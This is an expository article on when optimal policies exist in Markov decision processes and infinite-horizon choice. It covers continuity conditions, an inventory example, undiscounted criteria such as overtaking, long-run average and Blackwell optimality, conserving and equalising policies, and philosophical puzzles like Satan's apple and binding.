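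Without continuity conditions, even nearly optimal policies may not exist. Feinberg's 2025 survey cites an example by Blackwell in which the rewards and transitions are Borel measurable, but the optimal value is not, and for some ε no ε-optimal policy exists. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to allow universally measurable policies, a larger class for which expected rewards are still well defined. This removes the measurability problem but doesn't guarantee that every state has a best action.

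### How much stock to order

In Feinberg's inventory model, a shop decides in each period how much of a product to order, with no upper limit. The order arrives at once, customers then buy a random amount, and the shop owes them whatever it cannot supply.

Suppose each order costs 10 plus 2 per unit, and demand is 10 or 20 with equal probability. At the end of a period, the shop pays 1 for each unit left over and 6 for each unit it owes. The discount factor is 0.9.

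A shop with no stock could restock to 20 in every period. The first period then costs an average of 10 + 40 + 5 = 55, where 10 + 40 is for the order and 5 is for leftovers. Each later order replaces an average of 15 sold units, so a later period costs an average of 10 + 30 + 5 = 45. The discounted total is 55 + 0.9 × 45/(1 − 0.9) = 460.

A first order of *a* units costs 10 + 2*a* immediately. If *a* is above 225, the total cost exceeds 460 even if everything afterwards is free. The shop can therefore ignore all orders above 225, and the orders from 0 to 225 form a compact set. In practice, inf-compactness rules out very large orders because they cost too much.

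The fixed charge makes the cost discontinuous, because a tiny order costs about 10 more than no order. Lower semicontinuity allows this jump because the cost drops when the order reaches zero. If the shop paid the 10 only when it ordered nothing, a shop with plenty of stock could always do better with a smaller positive order, so it would have no best order.

The next period's stock equals the current stock plus the order minus demand. A small change in the order therefore changes the stock by the same small amount, so the transitions are weakly continuous. They are not setwise continuous, because a shop that starts with nothing has a 50% chance of ending with exactly 10 if it orders 20, but no chance if it orders 20.01. Since the transitions are weakly continuous, Feinberg's theorem for that case applies and guarantees an optimal policy.

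We can solve the Bellman equation for these numbers. The table gives the total discounted cost for a shop that starts with no stock and acts optimally after its first order.

| First order | Cost in the first period | Total discounted cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 531.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 483.0 |
| 20 | 55 | 460.0 |
| 30 | 85 | 467.5 |
| 40 | 115 | 478.4 |

The best first order is 20. The optimal policy restocks to 20 when stock is below about 15.65 and otherwise orders nothing. At a stock of 15, ordering 5 units costs 25 this period, while ordering nothing costs 26.5 (17.5 this period plus 0.9 × 10 to buy the missing 5 units next period). At a stock of 16, ordering nothing is better because it costs 22.2, while ordering 4 units costs 23.

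Policies with one stock level that triggers an order and another to restock to are not always optimal. Suppose the shop paid only 0.1 per period for each unit it owed. Owing a unit forever would then cost 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is less than the price of 2, and Feinberg's results show that never ordering would be optimal. If instead units and storage were free and demand had no upper limit, a larger order would always reduce the expected shortage, so there would be no best order size.

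The optimal order jumps from about 4.35 to 0 as stock passes 15.65, so no continuous policy is optimal from every starting stock. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* notes that this can be a problem for neural networks with continuous activation functions, which can represent only continuous policies.

A shop may also have to estimate demand from data. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) considers agents that guard against the worst case among plausible distributions. It gives conditions under which the robust Bellman equation has a unique solution and a deterministic stationary policy is optimal. It lists inventory control among the applications that meet its requirements on the model.

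### What to check

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that fails all of them may still have an optimum. Every row assumes a discount factor below 1 and Borel-measurable costs and transitions.

| What to verify | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| Rewards are bounded, and the supremum over actions is a measurable function of the state | The Bellman equation has one bounded solution, V*, and value iteration converges to it |
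| In addition, the agent can measurably select actions within any δ > 0 of the supremum | An ε-optimal policy exists for every ε > 0 |
| In addition, it can measurably select an action that reaches the supremum in every state | A stationary optimal policy exists (Ye) |
| Each state has finitely many actions, and costs have a lower bound | A stationary optimal policy exists, with no continuity condition on the state (Feinberg) |
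| Costs have a lower bound and are inf-compact in the action, and transitions are setwise continuous in the action | A stationary optimal policy exists, even if action sets are not compact (Feinberg and Kasyanov) |
| Costs have a lower bound and are K-inf-compact, and transitions are weakly continuous in the state and action | A stationary optimal policy exists, even if action sets are not compact (Feinberg) |

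## Judging endless futures without discounting

Most of the existence results so far rely on discounting, which keeps returns finite and makes rewards in the distant future negligible. Critics object to the second effect. At a discount factor of 0.97 per year, a benefit 100 years from now has about a twentieth of the weight of the same benefit today, even if it goes to people not yet born.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that the nation lasts forever and weighted all generations equally because he thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible", though he worked out the discounted case later in the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) reports that philosophers have tended to agree with him, while economists have tended to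 discount.

Ramsey objected to giving later people less weight merely because they live later. His objection does not apply to giving later years less weight because the world might end before then. If the world has a 1% chance of ending each year, an expected total already gives year t a weight of 0.99ᵗ.

An agent that does not discount can add up its rewards or take their long-run average. It can also compare the running totals of two streams (the overtaking criterion) or look for a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 (Blackwell optimality). The same problem may have an optimum under one of these criteria and none under another.

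### A cake that should last forever

The encyclopedia attributes to David Gale an example in which a society has a cake that never spoils and never grows. Suppose the cake has size 1 and eating an amount c in a day gives a utility of c/(1 + c). Eating it in equal shares over T days gives

T × (1/T)/(1 + 1/T) = T/(T + 1),

which is 1/2 for one day, 10/11 for ten days and 100/101 for a hundred. Spreading the cake over more days always helps. No plan reaches 1, because c/(1 + c) is less than c for any positive c and the amounts eaten add up to at most 1. The plans converge to eating nothing, which is worth 0, so the value drops at the limit, as it did for the agent that could always gain by acting later.

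Comparing running totals of reward doesn't identify a best plan for eating a finite cake over endless days. If a plan has unequal amounts on two days, replacing both with their average raises the total, because each extra bite on the same day adds less reward than the one before. The new plan's total is higher from the later of those two days on. So a best plan would have to set the same amount for every day. A finite cake can only last forever if that amount is zero, and eating nothing is the worst plan.

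With discounting, there is a best plan. It makes the discounted benefit of one more crumb, γᵗ/(1 + c)², the same on every day that anyone eats. For γ = 0.9, the cake lasts six days, with daily shares of about 33%, 26%, 19%, 13%, 7% and 2%. For γ = 0.99, it lasts 20 days. As γ approaches 1, the best plans also converge to eating nothing.

### Counting the shortfall from Bliss

Ramsey's nation can invest what it does not consume, so its income can grow. Ramsey assumed enjoyment has a highest obtainable level, which he called Bliss, and that the nation can reach or approach it. Total enjoyment is then infinite for many plans, but the total shortfall from Bliss can be finite, so he minimised the shortfall instead of maximising total enjoyment.

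For example, if Bliss is 4 per year, a plan with yearly enjoyments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, … has a total shortfall of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A plan with 0, 4, 4, 4, … has a total shortfall of 4, so it is better, although total enjoyment is infinite under both plans.

This leads to Ramsey's rule that the amount saved, multiplied by the utility of an extra pound of spending, should equal the shortfall from Bliss. In his illustration, a family earns £500 a year, Bliss is 8, and spending £200 gives a utility of 3, so the shortfall is 5. An extra pound of spending adds about 1/60 to utility, so saving £300 satisfies the rule, since 300/60 = 5. Keynes gave Ramsey a simple explanation of the rule. If the family saves one pound less, it gains 1/60 units of utility from spending that pound, but it reaches Bliss 1/300 of a year later and so loses 5/300 units, which is also 1/60. Ramsey admitted that the rule requires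 far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

The method does not work for the cake, because daily enjoyment must fade to zero and the shortfall from any higher level is then infinite under every plan. It also needs enjoyment to have an upper limit. The encyclopedia gives a model in which capital earns a constant return μ and the best share of income to save is

(μ − δ)/(σμ),

where δ is the discount rate and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a return of 5% and no discounting, σ = 1.5 gives a share of 67%. Utility has an upper limit when σ is above 1, so an optimum exists even without discounting. When σ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit. A discount rate of 3% then gives a share of 40%, and a rate of 0.1% gives 98%. At a rate of zero the formula gives 100%, which would mean never consuming anything. Any lower share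 loses in the long run to a slightly higher one, so there is no best share.

### Koopmans and the limits of ethical choice

Koopmans (1965), in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, studied a growing population whose output per worker depends on its capital per worker. He ran what he called "logical experiments", trying different discount rates to see what each would imply, rather than choosing a criterion on principle. He found that when the criterion counts the utility of consumption per head, zero is the smallest discount rate for which an optimal path exists.

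A negative discount rate gives later generations more weight than earlier ones. Koopmans explains that it would then always be better to wait longer before enjoying the benefit of an early sacrifice. Suppose one generation can give up 1 unit of utility so that a later one gains 1 unit, and each year of delay multiplies the weight of that gain by 1.01. Waiting t years is worth 1.01ᵗ − 1, which grows without limit, but waiting forever is worth −1.

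This model therefore only just allows generations to be treated equally, and only because its criterion ignores population size. If the criterion instead multiplies utility per head by population, larger generations count for more. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) notes that under this criterion, with population growth of 3% a year, an optimal path exists only if the discount rate is at least 3%. At 3%, discounting exactly offsets the growing weights. Giving each person equal weight would require a rate of zero, for which no optimal path exists. Stopping the calculation after a century would guarantee an optimum, but the plan would end in an arbitrary burst of consumption as capital ran down.

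Koopmans concludes that we should find out what an ethical criterion recommends in our circumstances before committing to it, and reconsider it if it recommends nothing. He calls this "adjusting preferences to opportunities", and writes that an endless future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". In the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one participant objected that the analysis showed only that people's preferences do not determine the best rate of interest, and that it did not restrict those preferences.

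Koopmans's argument is convincing for someone who needs a criterion that selects a plan, but weaker as an argument against giving people in different generations equal weight. With equal weights, sharing the cake over ten days is still better than eating it all today, even though no way of sharing it is best.

Koopmans and Diamond showed a related result that does not depend on a growth model. No numerical measure of endless streams can treat all generations equally, always increase when one generation gains and no other loses, and be continuous. The proof is short if two streams count as close when they agree for a long time from the start. Equal treatment gives the streams 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 0, 1, … the same value. These streams converge to a stream of zeros, so by continuity that stream has the same value. But the stream of zeros should have a lower value than 1, 0, 0, …,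 because one generation loses and none gains.

### Comparing running totals

The overtaking criterion, which Koopmans and von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965, compares two streams without giving either a number. One stream is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its running total is never smaller than the other's. So 2, 1, 1, 1, … is better than 1, 1, 1, 1, …, although both totals are infinite and both long-run averages are 1.

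The criterion leaves some streams incomparable. Suppose an agent must choose between receiving 1, 0, 0, 1 over and over and receiving 0, 1, 1, 0 over and over:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running total of 1, 0, 0, 1, … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Running total of 0, 1, 1, 0, … | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

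The difference swings between 1 and −1 forever, so neither stream is at least as good as the other, and the agent has no best option even though it has only two.

The same thing can happen in a small decision problem. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, describes an agent with three states and one choice that matters. Path A gives the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and path B gives c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The running total of A minus that of B alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, this difference keeps changing sign, so no policy is overtaking-optimal. Some economists use a weaker definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy overtakes it, so both paths are optimal.

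Another solution is to average the running differences over time. For Jonsson's two paths, this average approaches 1 − c, so A is better when c is below 1 and B when c is above 1. For the streams in the table, the average is 0, so they tie. This "average overtaking" criterion always has an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

Jonsson also shows that if a stationary policy is optimal among stationary policies under a ranking that meets five conditions, it is also optimal among them under average overtaking. The conditions include that raising one reward always improves a stream and that swapping two rewards makes no difference.

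### The long-run average

The average reward of a policy is the limit, as N grows, of its total reward after N steps divided by N. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) explains that when the share of time the agent spends in each state settles to a fixed value, this limit is the average of the rewards in each state, weighted by those shares.

The running average may not converge. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stream made of one 0, then two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s, and so on. Its average is 2/3 after every block of 1s and approaches 1/3 after the blocks of 0s, so it keeps swinging between these levels. Researchers therefore usually define a policy's value as the lower or upper limit of its averages, which always exists.

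Rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect the long-run average. In Jonsson's example, both paths have an average of 1 even if c is a million. Ties are therefore common, but an optimum may still not exist.

*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses an example from Puterman's textbook in which an agent starts on level 1 of an endless ladder. At each step, an agent on level n can stay there and earn 1 − 1/n, or climb one level and earn 0. A deterministic stationary policy either climbs forever, for an average reward of 0, or stops at some level n, for an average reward of 1 − 1/n. The supremum of these averages is 1, but no such policy attains it.

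An agent can do better if its policy depends on how long it has been on a level. For example, it can stay for n steps on level n and then climb. Its rewards are then 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, and so on. By the time it leaves level n, it has taken n(n + 3)/2 steps and earned n(n − 1)/2, for an average of (n − 1)/(n + 3). This is 0.69 after level 10, 0.96 after level 100 and 0.996 after level 1,000. The average converges to 1, so this policy is optimal.

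The agent can randomise instead of using memory. If it climbs from level n with probability 1/n, it spends an average of n steps there and still leaves every level eventually. Its expected reward per step on level n is (1 − 1/n)², which approaches 1 as it climbs, so its long-run average is 1. The ladder therefore has no optimum among deterministic stationary policies, but it has one if randomised or history-dependent policies are allowed.

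If the agent could never leave a level after staying on it once, even these policies would fail. Stopping on level n would earn an average of 1 − 1/n, and never stopping would earn 0. Any random mixture of these averages is also below 1.

### When the average has an optimum

Xia and colleagues apply the extreme value theorem to deterministic stationary policies, counting two policies as close when they agree on many of the first states. If each state has finitely many actions, one of these policies is optimal whenever the average is continuous. The average isn't continuous on the ladder, because policies that climb to ever higher levels before stopping have averages that approach 1, but they converge to climbing forever, which has an average of 0. If the agent instead minimises cost, and staying on level n costs 1/n while climbing costs nothing, the policies are the same but the average cost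 is continuous, and climbing forever is optimal.

With infinitely many actions, three states are enough to rule out an optimum. Suppose an agent waits in a hall that earns 0. At each step it chooses a number a from 0 to 1/2. With probability a it enters a room that earns 1 forever, and with probability a² it falls into a cellar that earns 0 forever. Otherwise it stays in the hall. If it always picks the same positive a, it ends up in the room with probability

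a/(a + a²) = 1/(1 + a),

which is 0.91 for a = 0.1 and 0.99 for a = 0.01. The supremum is 1. But any attempt to enter the room risks the cellar, and an agent that never tries earns nothing. No policy of any kind has an average of 1, although the set of actions is compact and the probabilities change continuously.

Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk (2024), in *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets*, list two cases in which finitely many states and compact action sets guarantee an optimum. In the first, the agent can get from any state to any other, which it can't do in the example of the room and the cellar. In the second, the transition probabilities available in each state are all mixtures of finitely many extreme ones.

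For infinitely many states, their theorem starts from the same continuity conditions on costs and transitions as the theorems for discounted costs, and adds a condition on what happens as discounting disappears. Let v_γ(s) be the lowest discounted cost from state s, and let m_γ be the greatest lower bound of these costs over all states. The gap v_γ(s) − m_γ is the extra discounted cost of starting in s instead of in the best state. The theorem requires that some policy has a finite average cost from some state and that, along some sequence of discount factors approaching 1, the gap does not tend to infinity for any state. A deterministic stationary policy is then optimal. Earlier theorems required the gap to stay bounded for all discount factors.

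The agent in the hall fails this condition. If we count each missed reward as a loss of 1, the total discounted loss is 1/(1 − γ) starting in the cellar and 0 starting in the room, so the gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The proof takes limits of the discounted problems to find a number w, a function u that is never negative and a policy f such that

c(s, f(s)) + E[u(s′)] ≤ w + u(s)

in every state, where c is the cost of one step. Applying this N times shows that the total expected cost over N steps is at most Nw + u(s). Dividing by N makes the last term vanish, so the average cost of f is at most w, and no policy can have a lower one.

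Without the condition that u is never negative, the inequality can hold with w below the average cost. Suppose a system moves from state s to s + 1 at every step, at a cost of 1 each time. The function u(s) = −s satisfies the inequality with w = 0, although the average cost is 1. Each step lowers u by 1, which offsets the cost, and this can continue forever because u has no lower bound. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues point out that the one-step inequality alone is enough when there are finitely many states, but not when there are infinitely many. They replace the usual condition on the growth of u, which involves a limit over time, with conditions that can be checked one transition at a time.

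### Optimal for every discount factor close to 1

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold below 1 up to, but not including, 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) states Blackwell's 1962 theorem that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy, and notes that the policy also maximises the long-run average reward.

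The theorem holds because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and at least one of them is optimal for each discount factor γ. From any state, the value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest of these values, the order of the policies never changes. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, the discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

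In Jonsson's example, path A has a higher discounted value than path B exactly when c is below 2/(1 + γ). If c = 1.5, A is better for γ below 1/3 and B is better for γ above 1/3, so B is Blackwell optimal. The criteria give different answers as c changes:

| c | Long-run average | Overtaking | Average overtaking | Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Tie | Incomparable | A | A |
| 1 | Tie | Incomparable | Tie | A |
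| 1.5 | Tie | Incomparable | B | B |
| 1,000 | Tie | B | B | B |

Blackwell optimality also ranks 1, 0, 0, 1, … above 0, 1, 1, 0, …. The first sequence's discounted value is higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²), which is positive for every γ below 1 but shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Someone who rejects discounting on principle might object that this advantage comes only from preferring earlier rewards, however slightly.

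When a task always ends within a fixed number of steps, a Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal without discounting. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this for reasoning tasks. The policy is at least as good as any other for every discount factor γ near 1, and this still holds in the limit as γ approaches 1.

The theorem can fail if the values are not ratios of polynomials. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) considers agents that plan for the worst case among a set of possible transition probabilities. Even with two actions, the actions' worst-case values can cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so neither action stays optimal. There is still a single policy that, for every ε above zero, is ε-optimal for all γ close enough to 1. In the cake problem, which has infinitely many states, the best plan lasts longer and longer as γ rises,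 so no plan is Blackwell optimal.

Blackwell-optimal policies are also optimal under many other ways of valuing the long run. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, consider evaluations that average all the rewards in a stream but give no weight to any single step. Using work by Neyman, they show that in a finite problem, a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every such evaluation that obeys the "time value of money" principle. Under this principle, one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is never lower.

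Without that principle, even a tiny problem can have no optimum. In an example from Flesch and colleagues, the agent repeatedly chooses either a reward of 1 now and 0 on the next step, or 0 now and 1 on the next step. Half of the evaluation is the average reward on odd steps. The other half puts its full weight on the even steps, and also on the multiples of 4, of 8, and of every higher power of 2. The agent can get full value from this second half by taking the later reward only at multiples of 2ⁿ, for any n, and the earlier reward the rest of the time. That gives a total value of 1 − 1/2ⁿ. A larger n is always better, but if the agent almost never takes the later reward, it loses the second half entirely and gets only 1/2. Flesch and colleagues prove that no strategy, even a randomised one, reaches 1.

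### Total reward and small changes of policy

Adding up rewards without discounting is now standard in some large language model training. The model often receives one reward at the end of its answer, so the total is finite. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, study whether policy-gradient methods, the usual training methods, still work without discounting. These methods make many small changes to the probabilities of actions, each in a direction that raises the policy's value.

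If there are finitely many states and actions, and every policy has finite expected gains and losses, an optimal policy exists. The agent that can always gain by acting later has a reward that depends on the time. Its state must therefore record the time and can take infinitely many values, so the agent is not a counterexample.

The optimum may still be out of reach of small changes. In one of Lee and Ryu's examples, an agent can stay where it is and receive 0, or leave and end up with −1. If it leaves with probability p at each step, its value V satisfies

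V = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × V,

so V = −1 for every p above 0. An agent that leaves with a probability of one in a million at each step will still leave eventually. But if p is exactly 0, it never leaves and its value is 0. The value jumps from −1 to 0 at the optimal policy, and nothing in the values of nearby policies points towards it.

The jump occurs because setting p to 0 changes which states the agent keeps returning to. Lee and Ryu call a state recurrent if the agent is certain to return to it, and transient otherwise. Expected rewards in recurrent states must be zero for the totals to be finite, so a policy's value depends only on its visits to transient states. In the example, the starting state is transient for any positive p, and the expected number of visits to it is 1/p. It becomes recurrent when p reaches 0.

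If a policy gives every action a positive probability, every transition that the environment allows can happen. All such policies therefore have the same recurrent and transient states. The expected number of visits to each transient state is finite and changes continuously with the action probabilities. The value also changes continuously with them. Language models normally give every possible next word a positive probability, so they stay within this set of policies.

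This removes the jump but may also exclude the optimum. In the example, every policy in the set is worth −1, while the best policy overall is worth 0. Lee and Ryu prove that if rewards are never negative, policies that give every action positive probability can come as close as we like to the optimal value. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one meets this condition.

Lee and Ryu restrict one of the methods they analyse to policies that give every action at least a fixed probability α. These policies form a compact set on which the value is continuous, so by the extreme value theorem at least one of them achieves the highest value in the set, even when the best policy overall lies outside it.

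## Checking that step-by-step choice carries out the best plan

Even when a best plan exists, an agent can choose an action with the highest achievable value at every step and still fail to carry out a best plan. Suppose a single reward of 1 stays available until the agent takes it, and there are no other rewards. At each step the agent can take the reward or wait. Without discounting, taking it at step 1,000 is worth as much as taking it at step 1, so the best achievable value V* stays at 1 until the agent takes the reward. Taking the reward gives 1 now and nothing later, while waiting gives nothing now but keeps a value of 1 achievable. The two actions therefore tie at every step, and an agent that always breaks the tie by waiting earns 0.

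An optimum does exist here, because "always take" earns 1 and no policy can earn more.

### Conserving and equalising

An action a is conserving in state s if it keeps the best achievable value intact:

r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] = V*(s).

A policy is conserving if, with probability 1, it takes only conserving actions. Groenewegen (1981), in *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games*, describes this as expecting no irrecoverable loss at any step. Taking the open offer is conserving, and so is waiting.

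A policy is equalising if the value that the agent has yet to collect tends to zero:

γⁿE[V*(sₙ)] → 0 as n grows,

where sₙ is the state after n steps. "Always take" is equalising, because the offer closes after one step. "Always wait" is not, because V* remains 1 forever.

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Dubins and Savage showed that a strategy for a gambling problem is optimal if and only if it has both properties. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) restated their result in standard probability theory and added conditions for a strategy to be ε-optimal. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) give a short proof for agents whose rewards are never negative.

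The proof works like bookkeeping. After n steps, add the expected discounted reward so far to γⁿE[V*(sₙ)], the value still available. At the start this balance is V*(s). A conserving action leaves it unchanged, because the reward exactly makes up for any fall in the value still available. Any other action lowers it, and no action can raise it. As n grows, the reward collected so far approaches V^π(s), the value of the policy. If V* is finite, it follows that

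V*(s) − V^π(s) = expected losses from non-conserving actions + limit of γⁿE[V*(sₙ)].

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the policy is optimal exactly when both are zero.

The shortfall can also be partial. Suppose the agent takes the open offer with probability 1/4 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3, and so on. The chance that it never takes the offer is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2, so the policy is worth 1/2. All the agent's actions are conserving, but it leaves half the value uncollected.

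The two properties also explain why the agent that earns 1 − 1/t by first acting at step t has no optimal policy. V* is 1 until the agent acts, and acting at step t loses 1/t, so the only conserving policy is "never act", which is not equalising.

### What discounting does

With γ = 0.9, waiting while the offer is open lowers the best achievable value from 1 to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so waiting is no longer conserving and the tie disappears. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and R, then V* is at most R/(1 − γ). The discounted value remaining after n steps is therefore at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), which tends to zero under any policy. Every policy is then equalising, so a policy is optimal if it is conserving. This is why, for discounted problems with bounded rewards, it was enough to find an action that reaches the supremum in every state.

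Discounting does not help if the offer grows as fast as the discount factor shrinks its value. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the offer starts at 1 and doubles with each step of waiting. Taking it after n steps is worth 0.5ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1, so taking and waiting are both conserving again, and waiting forever still earns 0.

If rewards are never positive, a conserving policy is optimal even without discounting. V* is then never positive either, so the total reward so far is never below the balance. A conserving policy keeps the balance at V*(s), so its total reward cannot end up below V*(s).

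### Offers that look good one at a time

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss several puzzles in which an agent accepts one favourable offer after another and ends up badly off. In "Trumped", Donald has just arrived in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven, followed by Purgatory forever, if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. Every evening after that, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Donald accepts each time and so spends eternity in Hell.

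Let a day in Heaven count as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. Accepting n deals and then stopping gives 2n days in Heaven and n days in Hell, for a total of 2n − n = n, so each further deal raises the total by 1. Accepting every deal gives −1 every day forever, because the days in Heaven never come.

In "Rouble trouble", a bank offers Donald ten numbered roubles on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. It repeats the offer with the next ten roubles after half an hour, then after a further quarter of an hour, and so on, making infinitely many offers within an hour. Each offer he accepts leaves him nine roubles richer. But if he accepts them all, he burns rouble n at the nth offer, so by the end of the hour he has burned every rouble he received.

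According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. If he will accept infinitely many of the bank's later offers, he will end up with nothing whether or not he accepts the first one. They add that "Trumped" leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will return with another offer if he refuses.

### Satan's apple

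Another of their puzzles doesn't depend on this mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10.

Satan asks Eve to consider piece 1. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, piece 1 adds 1/2 and she stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, and piece 1 still adds 1/2. Taking piece 1 therefore dominates refusing it, meaning that it is better whatever she does about the rest. The same holds for every other piece. But taking all of them is worth 1 − 10 = −9, which is worse than the 0 she gets by taking none.

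Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the supremum is 1, but no selection of pieces reaches it. The selections "first piece", "first two pieces", "first three pieces" and so on converge to "every piece", where the value falls from almost 1 to −9. Philosophers call it a discontinuity at infinity when a sequence of ever better choices converges to a much worse one.

Eve's utility is not a sum of separate rewards, because no single piece causes the expulsion. For such cases, Groenewegen calls a policy equalising if the expected gap between the best value still obtainable and the value of continuing the policy tends to zero. If Eve takes every piece, she always makes the conserving choice, since refusing piece n would lower the best obtainable value by 1/2ⁿ. But the best obtainable value remains 1 and her policy is worth −9, so the gap is always 10 and the policy is not equalising.

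### Choosing all the pieces at once

In one version of the puzzle, Eve makes a single decision about which pieces to take. Arntzenius and colleagues use an example about clothes to explain why Satan's argument still sounds convincing. If you are choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shirt, shoes and socks, then you should wear the green trousers. A finite wardrobe has at least one best outfit, and an outfit with other trousers can't be best because changing to the green ones would improve it.

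This proof assumes that a best outfit exists. If Eve had a best selection, it would include every piece, for the same reason that the best outfit includes the green trousers. But taking every piece is worth less than taking nothing, so she has no best selection, and the argument gives her no reason to include piece 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases, "rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options". They say Eve should look for a selection with a good outcome, such as the first million pieces, although a larger finite selection would always be slightly better. They treat McGee's bets the same way.

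### Choosing piece by piece

In the other version, Eve decides about the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes in a finite time. What she should do depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a future course of action. If she can, she may bind herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others. Her options are then much the same as when she chooses everything at once.

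If she can't bind herself, it matters how she expects her present choice to affect her later ones. Suppose she is confident that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all. She should then refuse it, because 0 is better than −9. Now suppose she has taken the first 100 pieces and is confident of the same about piece 101 and the pieces after it. She would then do best to stop, even though she has eaten most of the apple.

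The influence has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with pointing out that even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece would ruin the plan. Over infinitely many pieces, Eve would be certain to accept infinitely many. Binding must be just as reliable to help her.

Finally, suppose Eve is always certain that her present choice does not affect her later ones. Taking each piece is then better than refusing it, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take them all, even though she then has to leave the Garden. A plan that she can later revise does not help, because once she has taken the million pieces she planned to take, she still gains by taking one more.

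To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve's successive decisions with an infinite series of advisers, each of whom decides about one piece. The advisers cannot communicate and care only about Eve. No adviser can affect what the others do, so the best each can do for Eve is to let her have the piece they decide about.

This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent evaluates an act by what it would cause. Under evidential decision theory, the agent evaluates an act by the outcomes it should expect on learning that it has performed the act. If adviser 37 thinks the other advisers reason the same way, refusing piece 37 is evidence that they will refuse theirs too. An evidential decision theorist would count that as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, would not.

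They conclude that a perfectly rational agent can end up badly off because it cannot bind itself to a plan. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his desires. Eve's desires never change, but she too would benefit from being able to bind herself.

Arntzenius and colleagues apply the same view to an agent that does have a best plan. Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, like the agent with the open offer. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think he was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but didn't. If he could not have formed it, none of his decisions was irrational, and they see no further sense in which the whole sequence could be irrational.

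### Is lacking the power to bind an excuse?

This defence relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves.

Binding could mean having extra options, each of which leads straight to the outcome of some complete plan, or having the willpower to carry out any plan one makes. Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues need the extra options. Willpower alone would not help an Eve who always follows standard decision theory, because a plan to stop after a million pieces would require her to violate that theory when offered the next piece.

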